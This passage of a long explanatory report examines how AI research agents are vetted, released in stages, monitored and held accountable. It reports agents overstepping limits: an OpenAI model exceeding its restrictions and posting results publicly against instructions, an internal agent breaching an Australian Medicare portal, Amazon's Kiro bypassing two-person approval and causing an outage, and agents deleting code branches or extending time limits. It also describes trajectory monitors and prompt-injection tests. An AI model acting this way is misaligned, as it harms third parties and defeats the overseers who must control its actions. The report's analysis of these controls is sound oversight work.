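Edison began selling Kosmos to everyone the day it announced the system, with some free runs for academics. Rodriques and Hinks warned buyers that prompting it well takes some time to learn and that the interface still had rough edges. Most outside users were probably operating it themselves for the first time. The $200 price per run may have deterred casual users, but it is not evidence of what a buyer intends.

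| System | Who may use it | What the developer checks | What the user must promise | How access changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Researchers who register; companies in a private preview | The organisation during the tester stage; now the registration and, by classifier, each research goal | To take responsibility for decisions based on the output | From selected testers (February 2025) to registration (from May 2026) |
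| GPT-Rosalind | Approved institutions and their authorised staff | Identity, research purpose, governance and security | Internal use, restricted accounts, and qualified review before results inform major decisions | From US companies (April 2026) to institutions worldwide (September) and a free plan for US university labs (October) |
| Claude Science | Subscribers to a paid plan | The subscription | Anthropic's general usage rules | Free or discounted seats for academic and nonprofit scientists |
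| Kosmos | Anyone at launch; now approved applicants, with the old interface open for a limited time | Payment at launch; now an application | Edison's general terms at launch | From the public (November 2025) to applicants (May 2026) |

Edison narrowed access to Kosmos when it rebuilt the system as a product for drug companies. The change therefore looks like a commercial decision, and it is not evidence that the open launch went wrong.

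### How an institution applies for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, lists the steps for getting access. Someone with authority to represent the organisation signs in, verifies the organisation, describes the research and intended use, and submits the request. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and activates access. An administrator then gives the approved users permission to use the model. Approval covers a particular organisation or lab, so if OpenAI had approved the immunology department at our biologist's university, her university email address would not give her access.

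OpenAI judges applications by three principles, listed in *Request access*, its form from the preview period. Beneficial use means legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science or strengthening biodefence. Strong governance means the organisation has a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. Controlled access means only people with an approved need get accounts, they lose them promptly when the need ends, and the accounts are well protected. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check.

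An applicant can document its security controls, but OpenAI has to judge whether the research has a "clear public benefit." OpenAI gives no threshold or examples of rejected projects with this principle, so applicants can't be sure in advance whether they qualify, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treats similar applicants alike. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks, which should catch fake companies and some companies that OpenAI could not hold accountable.

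Customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff and may not build it into a product for others. OpenAI publishes fuller contract terms for a related programme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which gives vetted organisations its mainline models instead of GPT-Rosalind. Under those terms, giving false information on the form is a material breach. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover the costs of third-party claims over use that violated the terms.

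An institution can pass vetting and still include people who would misuse the model. Suppose 100 approved institutions each give accounts to 100 people, and one such person in 10,000 would misuse the model. The chance that at least one account holder would do so is about 63%. OpenAI therefore requires customers to control insider risk, but this safeguard depends partly on the least careful customer.

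### What approval gives the user

OpenAI uses an institution's application to decide which of two tiers it qualifies for. The Research tier supports frontier biology and includes versions 5.5 and 6 of the model, though only a limited set of approved Research organisations can use version 6. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and interpreting protocols. It runs on version 5.5 with its own biological safeguards and stricter monitoring, and customers need another review to move up to Research. Our biologist's flippase analysis would probably fit Discovery, but OpenAI doesn't describe that tier's safeguards in detail on its help page, so she couldn't know beforehand whether a question about a gene-carrying virus would get an answer.

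One of OpenAI's tests gives some idea of what vetting keeps from the public. Its questions, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cover obscure knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Infobae reports that version 6 refused 9.4% of them, while GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights and is publicly available, refused 29.2%. Version 6 is still stricter than its predecessor, version 5.5, which refused 1.8%. Version 6 was right on 78.3% of the questions and Astra on 63.3%, judged by each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts.

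On this test, an approved user gains about 15 percentage points over someone using Astra. The real gap is probably larger, because the public products also have filters outside the model. To estimate knowledge that refusals might hide, OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Version 6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of high capability. The test measures knowledge, and OpenAI cautions that such tests do not fully measure the ability to cause biological harm.

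Two programmes offer GPT-Rosalind free to selected groups. OpenAI announced the first, for teams building tools against epidemics and biological attacks, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026). One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

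Applicants to the programme for builders explain the problem, why AI would help, what success would look like and how they will work responsibly (OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*). OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. This priority suits a model of how an outbreak spreads better than a study of which dangerous DNA orders get past screening, because publishing the study could help people evade it.

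Under the second programme, the Rosalind Academic Plan of October 2026, approved labs receive up to 30 seats in ChatGPT Business for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The lab must belong to a US university, and its head or a designated lead applies. The plan does not include the programming interface (API) that labs need to call the model from their own software. The privacy arrangements for OpenAI's Enterprise customers do not automatically apply either, so a lab with patient data would have to settle which arrangements do before uploading anything.

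### What each stage of a release can show

Staged release means opening a system to larger and larger groups, with a review between stages. By running an agent themselves, developers and their collaborators learn whether it can produce anything useful. Vetted testers bring data and wording that the developers did not anticipate, and show whether a competent outsider can operate the agent and notice its mistakes. Paying institutions may run it thousands of times, which reveals rarer failures. Only an open release shows how careless or hostile strangers use it.

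This limits what a developer can learn from a vetted stage. A year without misuse by drug companies is reassuring about those companies, but it is weak evidence about the people whom vetting kept out. To learn about them, a developer can hire experts to try to obtain dangerous help, or study the attempts that filters catch in its public products.

Error rates carry over better from one group to the next, but rare errors take a long time to measure. Suppose a developer expects 100,000 runs a month after widening access and will tolerate at most ten serious failures among them, a rate of 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30,000 checked runs with no serious failures. A group of testers making 1,000 runs a month would take two and a half years to provide them. In practice, a developer has to widen access sooner and be able to limit the damage from rare failures.

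Before giving access to more users, a developer would need to know the agent's error rate in its current users' work, with serious errors counted separately, and have some measure of how many planted errors those users catch. It would also need to know how often its safeguards miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. It should have shown, in a drill or a real case, that it can cut off an account quickly. A developer that sets the pass marks only after seeing the results can easily choose marks it already meets, especially with customers waiting.

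A developer also learns more if it changes one thing at a time. In June 2026, OpenAI released version 5.5 and, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), opened access beyond the United States in the same update, with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk among the new partners. If failures had become more frequent, OpenAI would have had difficulty telling whether the model or the new users were responsible. It released version 6 more carefully, keeping the eligibility rules unchanged and limiting the model to some of the institutions already in the Research tier. For the first two weeks, the model was off in Enterprise accounts unless an administrator enabled it.

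As of the end of November 2026, none of the four developers appears to have published criteria for moving a research agent from one stage to the next. OpenAI publishes its principles for admitting an institution, and its Preparedness Framework classifies models by how dangerous their capabilities are. OpenAI rated version 5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry, below "Critical", and an internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards. These rules determine what protection a model needs at launch, but not what results are required before the next group gets access. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) includes a notice dated 11 September that ended the preview and gave the date when prices would take effect, but didn't report what the preview had found. OpenAI may have reviewed the findings privately, but outsiders can't assess that review.

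### Does vetting favour large American institutions?

heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported that only US corporate customers could use the model at launch. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, along with one nonprofit, the Allen Institute. The access conditions also place a greater burden on small groups. If the required policies and security controls took 200 hours to set up, that would be 12 minutes per user for a company with 1,000 users, but a full working week per person for a lab of five. The lab's research could be just as legitimate, and a rich institution could have excellent paperwork but careless staff.

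OpenAI says the restrictions address a real danger. Yunyun Wang, its life sciences product lead, said the goal was to allow as much use as possible while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. A large, established organisation is also easier to trace and hold to a contract. Axios also reports that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Their proposal concerns training data rather than access to finished models, but it shows that many scientists outside OpenAI are also worried.

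OpenAI lets anyone use the life sciences plugins in Codex, but only qualified customers can run them with GPT-Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*).

The later extensions partly answer the objection. Companies and public-health bodies outside the United States can now apply, and the biodefence programme was open to applicants worldwide from the start, including nonprofits and smaller companies. University labs outside the United States have fewer options. A lab in Nairobi, for example, can't use the free academic plan, so it would need an institutional agreement at published prices or a project that counts as biodefence. A study of ageing mouse neurons wouldn't qualify as biodefence. A colleague at an approved institution couldn't share access either, because these institutions may not open the model to outside users.

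OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of advanced AI should not be concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs". It offered researchers free ChatGPT access, and by 10 August it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats. It allocated the first 10,000 seats, about 15% of that demand, by lottery. In November, it expanded the scheme to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). The scheme is generous and will help many people with ordinary research, but it provides the general models, which refuse more of the questions that biologists might need GPT-Rosalind to answer.

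Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lets academic and nonprofit researchers worldwide start for free, with as few as one seat and Claude Science included. Small labs can join easily, but Anthropic may send their virology questions to a weaker model unless it vets the researcher separately. Governments can also restrict access. When Claude Science launched, The Next Web reported that the US government had moved to block foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

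The eligibility rules alone don't show whether OpenAI's reviewers favour large American applicants among those who qualify. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many institutions applied, how many it approved, or where they were. It tells biodefence applicants that it can't give detailed feedback on rejected proposals. OpenAI could easily publish approval rates by country and size of institution, which would show whether the problem lies in the rules, the reviewers' decisions or who applies.

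### Agents that anyone can download

The developers of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory can't vet users because they have published the code. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer and delete any checks it contains. The developers have no user accounts to suspend and can't recall the copies.

Sakana AI's licence for The AI Scientist derives from the Responsible AI Licenses, which prohibit certain harmful uses, and requires users to disclose prominently that AI was used in any resulting paper. The project's instructions warn that the system runs code written by a language model, and that this code may use dangerous software packages or access the web. They advise users to isolate the system from the rest of their machine. Agent Laboratory's developers ask users to disclose the AI's role, but they chose the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays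 with the code.

A licence has some force against a university or company with a reputation to protect. To enforce it against a paper mill, Sakana AI would have to discover that a paper came from its system, find out who ran it, and go to court. OpenAI, by contrast, can switch off a customer's access.

Outsiders can examine and change open code, an advantage over a vetted product. The Carnegie Mellon team could reverse the test scores inside The AI Scientist's selection step because it had the code, and anyone can now repair that step. By contrast, Nusrat and Nusrat could only test what Kosmos reported.

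Some control remains even over a downloaded agent, because it needs a language model to run. If the user connects it to a commercial model, the provider's filters and account checks still apply. OpenAI's free plugins work this way. Anyone can install them, but the company decides who gets GPT-Rosalind. If the user instead connects the agent to a model with freely downloadable weights, the provider's filters and checks no longer apply, and only the licence and the warnings remain.

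## How are agents monitored and stopped after release?

Vetting controls who may use an agent, and filters control what they may ask of it. Neither does much to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder while carrying out an approved user's harmless request.

### What an agent can reach

An agent running on a scientist's computer can often do whatever she can do there. If our biologist keeps only one copy of her expression table, the agent can overwrite it. The University of Vermont warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with no restrictions on files, so it may reach protected university data or authentication keys stored there. Anyone who obtained such a key could log in to the laboratory's accounts under her name.

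Experts have these accidents too. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such cases to models taking initiative the user did not intend.

Agents can also use up computing resources. In 2024, the first version of The AI Scientist ran with very little isolation from its developers' machines. The Stack reports that one run kept starting new processes until a person intervened, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The system also tried to extend the two-hour limit on its experiments, although Chris Lu, one of its developers, told the site that the prompts had never mentioned it. A research institute can set limits outside the agent's control. *Using Agentic AI on the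 Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tells researchers to run long tasks as batch jobs with caps on unattended runs.

### How Claude Science asks for permission

By default, Claude Science runs the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Core concepts*, code in the sandbox can connect only to package managers, featured scientific databases and sites that the user or her organisation has approved. On macOS and Linux, the code can write only to folders she has opened to it, folders that the app provides and temporary storage. When the agent needs a new kind of access, the app shows a permission card, and she can deny the request or approve it for one use, for the conversation, for the project or everywhere. Most standing approvals appear in a list where she can revoke them, although revoking one won't bring back data that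 the agent has already sent.

Anthropic tells users not to rely on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. Code in one project can read the saved outputs of all the user's other projects. If the biologist also does confidential work for a drug company, she should keep it out of the same installation. The sandbox doesn't cover jobs on the laboratory's cluster. Anthropic's *Admin controls* explains that these run with the user's rights, which on a shared cluster may include access to her colleagues' data.

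The agent can also rent computing power from Modal, a cloud service, through the user's own account. According to Anthropic's *Compute providers*, a card shows the machine and the longest time she could be billed for, but the app has no ceiling on total spending. By default, up to ten jobs can run at once for up to 12 hours each. If she approves jobs for a whole project, one overnight batch could use 120 machine-hours, costing $480 at an assumed $4 an hour. The jobs keep running and adding charges after she closes the app, so she needs to set a spending limit with Modal.

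At launch, Anthropic presented asking the user before acting as a central part of Claude Science's design. It has since added auto mode, in which the agent runs code and calls outside tools without asking about every step. An automatic check reviews these actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Auto mode is on by default for Team customers and off by default for Enterprise customers.

The company's evidence for this change comes from Claude Code, where users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused less often as they saw more requests,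 and the refusal rate was only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They refused only six of the commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers had no work of their own at stake, so a biologist with only one dataset might look more carefully. Anthropic also designed the study, and dangerous commands may differ between software development and data analysis. Still, the finding that people stop reading frequent requests is plausible. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. The biologist would probably do better to study the agent's plan closely than to approve fifty requests one by one.

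Research agents also read web pages and papers written by strangers, which may contain instructions, planted or accidental, that the agent mistakes for its user's. Anthropic screens retrieved content for planted instructions. In tests it commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The attacks were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If only the scenarios count as independent, the success rate could still be as high as about 4%, the 95% upper bound under the 3/n rule.

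### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

The most detailed public account of stopping an agent is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI used only internally and on a limited basis. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its restrictions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour.

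In one internal test, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for code. Nobody had planted those instructions to mislead the model, so the test shows that ordinary text in an agent's working materials can override what the user asked for.

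OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The other participants gained, and OpenAI seems to have lost little. But if an agent had posted our biologist's flippase result a year before she was ready to publish, deleting the post would not have restored her lead.

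OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole run and gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done. It tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

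OpenAI did not publish how many incidents it replayed or how many the monitor caught. Because the tests came from known failures, they provide little evidence about new kinds, and chance can make a replay unfold differently from the original. A scientist may also disagree about what counts as "low severity". One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine if it hadn't timed out. On a laboratory server, that could end an analysis that had been running for a week.

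Still, the order of events was sensible. A small group used the model first, under monitoring, and OpenAI could withdraw access. Developers who release an agent to thousands of scientists at once have fewer chances to intervene before the damage spreads, which is one reason for the staged releases described earlier.

### How trajectory monitoring works

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, say that a log should record the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the result for each step. In the biologist's run, the agent might reason that two mice look like outliers, propose dropping them, run the code and get back a table of 21 animals.

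Older controls judge each action separately. A **trajectory monitor** checks the sequence of actions as it grows, so it can catch a series of acceptable steps that together produce a result the user would not have approved. OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from expected patterns. Five attempts to open a collaborator's folder by different routes would suggest that the agent is working around a refusal, though one failed attempt would mean little.

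When OpenAI's monitor detects suspicious activity, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and may let it continue if she thinks the alarm was false. Claude Code's automatic check instead blocks a single action and lets the agent try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In both products, the person who makes the final decision wants the result and may be inclined to click "continue". Pauses should be rarer than permission cards and may get more attention, as plans do. OpenAI has not published how often users overrule its monitor or how often they are right to do so.

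False alarms waste the most time when nobody is there to respond. Suppose a monitor checks a 12-hour run 50 times and wrongly pauses it at one check in 1,000. It will stop about 5% of harmless runs. If the biologist starts her runs in the evening and looks at them in the morning, she loses about six hours to each mistaken pause, or 18 minutes averaged over all runs. If the monitor is wrong at one check in 100, it will stop about 40% of harmless runs, and the average loss rises to roughly two and a half hours per run. Many users would turn off such a monitor. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

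Reading a trajectory is also difficult. A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Errors often surface long after the step that caused them, and Huo and colleagues note that even the best models are only modestly accurate at locating that step. A monitor that looks for broken rules will also miss most scientific errors, such as mixing up the values for two mice, because they don't exceed the agent's permissions.

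### A routine for after release

Huo and colleagues give organisations a checklist for running agents of any kind. Applied to research agents, its advice for after release consists of four practices.

The developer should regularly have experts read a sample of complete runs. A random sample measures common errors well but can easily miss rare ones. If scientists make 10,000 runs a month and ten of them fail badly, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. If automatic alerts flag 200 runs that include six of the ten, reading 100 of the flagged runs will find three bad ones on average. The developer needs both kinds of sample, since only the random one can show what the alerts miss.

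Users also need an easy way to report problems, and each report should link to the matching trajectory. A complaint that "the correlation looks wrong" is hard to act on without the code and data used to compute it. Reports also reveal cases that the developer did not think to test.

After each model update, the developer should repeat its earlier tests, running each more than once because agents are inconsistent. If the old version gets 90 of 100 test analyses right and the new one gets 85, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, the developer would need about 680 runs of each version.

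Finally, before release, the developer needs to settle on a rollback procedure, a way to return to an earlier version. For a research agent, restoring the old version is not enough, because the faulty one may have produced analyses that scientists are still using. The developer would also have to tell them which results to check. Anthropic's definition of Claude Science's provenance record does not mention the model version, which scientists would need to look up after such a warning.

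Huo and colleagues also suggest letting an agent retry after a failure, with corrected instructions. In research, an agent that retries until an analysis "works" may report the best of many runs, so its report should include the failed attempts.

The four developers have published little about these practices for their research agents. Some of the entries below concern related programmes or safety alone.

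| Practice | What developers have published, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sampling of users' runs | Apparently nothing. Edison's 2025 check used three reports that it chose itself |
| User reports | Anthropic collects feedback when safeguards pause a chat in Claude Science. OpenAI's related biology programme requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| Re-testing after updates | OpenAI published safety tests for GPT-Rosalind versions 5.5 and 6. Google reported one outside evaluation of Co-Scientist for misuse, which led to new filters |
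| Rollback and shutdown | OpenAI can suspend customers in its biology programme. Anthropic requires a minimum version of Claude Science on Team and Enterprise plans |

Neither OpenAI's nor Google's tests measure whether an update made the agent's research less accurate.

According to Anthropic, a customer's administrators can also restrict the agent by turning off its connections to clusters, Modal and other services, and the change reaches running apps within a few minutes. This blocks new jobs but does not end those already running, which someone has to stop separately.

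### Unpublished research in the logs

All of these practices require someone to keep records of what scientists do, and sometimes to read them. Huo and colleagues advise keeping trajectories for at least as long as the rollout lasts. A biologist with an unpublished finding, or a company with an unpatented molecule, would prefer that no records be kept.

Every request that Claude Science sends to the model includes the conversation so far, with the contents of files Claude has read and the output of its code (Anthropic, *How Claude Science works with your data*). If the biologist asks the agent to look through the table, the rows it reads go to Anthropic, but if her code processes the table and returns only a summary, the individual rows are not sent.

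Anthropic logs these requests. For the models it calls Covered Models, it keeps the logs for 30 days to support its safety work, and its general policy allows it to keep content flagged by automated systems for longer. Staff may read the logs only for a specific reason, such as flagged content, a security incident or a legal duty. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic may not train models on the content unless the customer allows it. On individual plans, the user's privacy settings apply. These rules protect scientists, but they probably also prevent Anthropic's staff from reading a random sample of runs to look for scientific mistakes. The company could ask users to volunteer their runs, but that sample would be biased.

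Some organisations can use Claude Code under a zero-data-retention agreement. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, Anthropic grants these agreements to each organisation separately after checking that it is eligible. Anthropic does not offer them for Claude Science, and it tells users to keep protected health information out of the app, so a hospital researcher with identifiable patient records would need another tool.

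A third arrangement leaves the records with the customer. On Anthropic's developer platform, customers can run an agent's tools in their own environment. Anthropic says that conversation content and tool outputs then stay there, and that the customer is responsible for keeping, redacting or deleting them. Through a beta feature, enterprise customers of Claude Science can also receive transcripts of their members' sessions and keep them, for six years by default. With such records, a university could investigate a failure without showing the run to a company's staff. But it would hold a searchable record of its doctoral students' half-formed ideas, and would need its own rules about who may read it.

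Deleting logs quickly makes it harder to discover problems later. In the Medicare incident described below, OpenAI found the problem 54 days after it happened, by reviewing old runs. The run was internal, so customer privacy was not an obstacle. If it had been a customer's run with 30-day log retention, the log would have been deleted more than three weeks before anyone looked, unless an automatic system had flagged it in time.

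### Telling outsiders: the Medicare portal

An agent can also harm people who have never used it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

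No malicious user was involved, and there would have been no reason for a request filter to block a question about health spending. Outside users could ask a released research agent the same question.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
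| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

About two-thirds of the delay before the email was time in which OpenAI had not noticed the breach. The breach was a month old when the company published its account of the long-running model on 20 July. OpenAI found it only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident in July, which led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Australian government systems also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony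 Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

The other 29 days are harder to excuse, especially since OpenAI gives its own biology customers 24 hours to report suspected misuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company has some reason to wait, since a first report may be wrong. But the portal stayed vulnerable in the meantime, and the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about. A short warning followed by a full report would have alerted the agency sooner and still given OpenAI time to finish its investigation.

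The choice of address also caused delays. OpenAI used an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. A developer whose agents query hundreds of scientific databases could collect a security contact for each one in advance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian MPs in October and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose them (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government would make reporting compulsory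 and create a regulator that could impose large fines.

According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report before they have all the facts. The government has not yet said how long they will have to report.

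## Who is responsible for the results, and who gets the credit?

Reporting rules like Australia's cover agents that break into systems or cause similar harm. They would do little for our biologist if an agent gave her a false claim about flippases and she spent six months testing it. Who bears that loss depends first on the terms she accepted when she signed up.

### What the terms promise

Google DeepMind makes users responsible for the decisions they base on Co-Scientist's output, which is typical. The *Terms of use* for scienceOS, a smaller AI research tool, likewise make users responsible for what they enter and how they use the output.

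Anthropic's terms for companies that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud are more detailed, though they cover the model and not Claude Science. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer also acknowledges that factual statements may be false, incomplete or misleading, and must warn its own users to check them independently. A university that built an agent for its biologists on this service would have to give them that warning.

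Cognition sells a coding agent, and its *Master Services Agreement* has almost the same sentence about reviewing output. The agreement then disclaims all liability for the consequences if a customer accepts output or fails to review it. Ai2 describes its services as "not intended to be accurate or reliable, but rather as research tools".

Edison Scientific is the only one of these companies to publish a figure for how often experts agree with its agents' data analyses. Its *FAQ* gives a rate above 75%, which is consistent with the 85.5% that Edison measured for Kosmos in 2025. These figures describe past performance and don't guarantee that the next run will be correct. A user who gets a wrong answer can press the thumbs-down button or rephrase the question.

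Another of Cognition's clauses conflicts with making customers responsible. It bars them from publishing benchmarks or other information about the service's performance without the company's written approval. If Edison had a similar clause, it could have blocked Nusrat and Nusrat's audit of Kosmos. Without published information about how often an agent fails, users can hardly judge how much checking it needs.

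Developers have a reasonable motive for refusing liability. A Kosmos run cost $200 at launch. If one run in fifty led a customer to waste $50,000 of laboratory work, a developer that covered those losses would have to add $1,000 to the price of every run, and careful laboratories would be paying for the losses of careless ones.

### When should the user answer for errors?

Users choose the question, know their data and decide what to do with the answer, so they can often prevent harm more easily than anyone else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The biologist can easily notice that a plot leaves out one of her mice, but the developer doesn't know how many she has. Anthropic advertises that Claude Science produces "auditable artifacts", and a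 user who has such a record and can read it has little excuse for missing an error like this.

Calabresi's principle makes the developer responsible for other faults. The AI Scientist, for example, has a step that favours high test scores, which its developers could fix once. If 10,000 users each spent two hours looking for it, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, and many would still miss it.

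A run may also involve too much work for a user to check in full. At ten minutes per paper, checking how an average Kosmos run read its 1,500 papers would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. It is fair to expect the biologist to check the claims she plans to act on, but that won't reveal papers the agent missed, and a user who can't program can't check the code at all. Anthropic promotes Claude Science with a quotation from such a user. A company that sells people work beyond their expertise can hardly expect them to catch every mistake in it.

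The developer or the user's employer often decides how much the user can check. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly documented incidents with deployed AI agents. They concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent. Public incident collections can't show how common such failures are, and this one also includes chatbot incidents. But the study supports the modest conclusion that a person who could not have seen or stopped an action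 should not bear all the blame for it.

The main objection is that scientists are already responsible for things they can't fully check. A biologist who publishes gene sequences has not inspected the optics of the sequencing machine, and she may not understand her co-author's statistics. If the sequences or the statistics turn out to be wrong, she still has to correct the paper. Science could not work if authors vouched only for what they had personally verified.

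Scientists have grounds for trusting instruments and co-authors that they mostly lack for research agents. A sequencing machine estimates the chance of error for each letter of DNA it reads, and the laboratory can test it on a sample with a known sequence. A co-author has training and a reputation to lose, and can answer a journal's questions. Most journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. No developer appears to have published an error rate for research agents in real use, and an agent's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy.

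Part of the disagreement goes away if the author's responsibility to readers is separated from the developer's responsibility to the author. Readers of a paper need one accountable person, and that should be an author who chose to use the agent. It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible to that author for faults that only the developer could measure or repair, but the terms above don't make this distinction.

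### Deloitte repays part of its fee

An Australian case illustrates the first of these relationships. In July 2025, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report assessed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of and that did not fit her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

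In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-4o was a general AI tool, not a research agent, and Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the tool had caused the errors. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

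Deloitte bore the cost although the department held the licence for the AI tool. Developers intend their terms to produce this outcome, and it seems right here because Deloitte had qualified staff and looking up a reference takes minutes. Repeating one of Kosmos's analyses takes an expert hours, so the case is weak evidence about errors that are hard to find. Unlike readers of a scientific paper, the department also had a contract and an unpaid or recoverable fee to bargain with. The settlement happened only because an outsider recognised a colleague's name next to an implausible title.

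### What the law requires

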